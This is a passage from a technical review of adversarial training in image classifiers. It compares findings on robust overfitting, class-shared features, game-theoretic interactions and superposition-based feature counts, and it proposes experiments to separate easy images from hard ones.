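At a budget of 0.4, using the shared features makes the classifier less robust. In this model, adversarial training drops them at exactly the budget beyond which a small weight on them starts to lower robust accuracy, so dropping them at that point is correct.

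The calculation also averages over the whole data distribution, so there is no finite training set to overfit. It can explain why larger budgets reduce sharing, but not why robust test accuracy falls late in training.

### A cause of robust overfitting or a sign of it

The experiments don't settle this either. At 8/255, the last checkpoint has much lower CAS than the epoch-10 network but is almost six points more robust. Sharing therefore can't determine robustness by itself, though losing it might still reduce the final network's accuracy.

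In fast adversarial training, which uses one attack step, robust accuracy can suddenly fall to almost zero. Wei and colleagues found that CAS then drops to 2.1. They present this as evidence for the same mechanism, but a network that no longer classifies attacked images correctly has probably lost most of its robust features, whether shared or not.

Memorisation could produce the same decline in CAS. If a network fits an unusual car through details found only in that picture, those details support "car" and no other class, so the attribution vectors become less similar. Wei and colleagues agree that memorisation happens at this stage and treat it as a second process alongside the forgetting of shared features. Distillation and smaller budgets also reduce the pressure to memorise, so their effects on CAS could come from either process.

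A direct test would keep training on one-hot labels after the best epoch but add a penalty that holds the similarities at their peak. If robust accuracy still fell, the loss of sharing would be only a symptom of the decline, not its cause. For now, the finding favours using a teacher's guidance, or any targets that rank the wrong classes sensibly, but it doesn't show that hard images cause the loss of sharing.

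### Interactions between parts of an image

An older analysis appears to contradict the claim that robust networks share more features between classes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, treat parts of an image as players in a game whose reward is the network's output. Suppose the network already sees a set $S$ of parts, and let $G_S$ be the rise in its output from seeing more. The interaction between two further parts, $i$ and $j$, is the rise they produce together minus the rises they produce separately:

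$$I_S(i,j) = G_S(i,j) - G_S(i) - G_S(j)$$

If two parts of a wheel raise the output by 1 each when shown separately but by 5 when shown together, their interaction is 3. The order of an interaction is the number of parts in $S$. Low-order interactions describe small local patterns, while high-order interactions involve most of the image.

Ren and colleagues found that attacks on ImageNet networks mostly disrupt high-order interactions, which involve large parts of the image. In a standard ResNet-18, attacks reduced interactions involving 95% of the image from 0.01 to −0.059 but changed low-order ones little. High-order interactions were more stable in adversarially trained networks.

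They explain this with a measure of how consistently two parts of an image interact to affect a class's output as the rest of the image varies. The measure divides the absolute value of the average interaction by the average absolute value. Interactions of 2, 1, 2 and 1 in four contexts score 1, and interactions of 2, −1, 1 and −2 score 0. Adversarially trained networks scored higher than normally trained ones, especially at low orders, which Ren and colleagues interpret as learning more category-specific local features. If so, an attacker would find it hard to get a peacock classified as a bicycle by recombining the peacock's local features.

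Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found much lower CAS in standard networks than in most adversarially trained ones. The two results are compatible, because a consistent effect on one class doesn't rule out the same effect on another. A pair of wheel parts that always supports "car" scores 1 on the interaction measure even if it always supports "truck" too. The measure therefore doesn't test whether classes share features, and it isn't evidence for any of the four views about hard examples over the others.

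### Counting features

Attribution vectors treat each unit in the last layer as one feature, but a network may use overlapping directions to represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. An attacker could exploit many small overlaps at once, as with the dense mixtures in feature purification.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate overlapping features. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn its output into a feature count:

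$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity. Ten equally active features count as 10. If one of the ten has 91% of the activity and the other nine have 1% each, the count is 1.6.

In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the count by up to half in early layers and increased it up to fourfold in deep ones. The increase disappeared in a network a quarter as wide. Across smaller networks and simpler datasets, Bereska and colleagues found that counts tended to rise when the task was easy for the network's size and fall when it was hard. They used attack strengths from 0.1 to 0.3. If these are on the usual scale from 0 to 1, even the weakest is about three times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the pattern may differ at that budget.

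Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report the opposite trend. In toy networks, where they could measure superposition directly, adversarial training reduced it. For ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet, they used the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a proxy. More robust models had lower errors at the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But reconstruction would also get easier if each image activated fewer of the same features, even if just as many features overlapped.

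The disagreement may come from the task. ImageNet has far more classes than CIFAR-10, so a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet may have no spare capacity for extra features. That would fit the pattern Bereska and colleagues found, although the two papers also use different proxies.

Neither proxy measures what the features are used for, so a fourfold increase in deep layers could come from useful new features or from details of memorised images. The count also changes with the dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing counts only under identical settings. The dependence on width gives some support to the idea that robust learning needs capacity, but it doesn't show that the extra capacity is used to fit hard examples.

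### Separating easy images from hard ones

Few studies measure features separately for easy and hard images. Wei and colleagues average their attribution vectors over whole classes, and most images in a class may be easy. Ren and colleagues average their interactions over images. The visualisation of CKTAT's features doesn't separate easy images from hard ones either.

The attribution method could be adapted to fill this gap. One could train a network with only half of the hardest images, then compare the attribution vectors of the two halves at the best and last epochs. If the network learns something general from the half it trains on, the same features should support the correct class in both halves. If it memorises those images, the features that raise their correct logits should contribute little in the held-out half.
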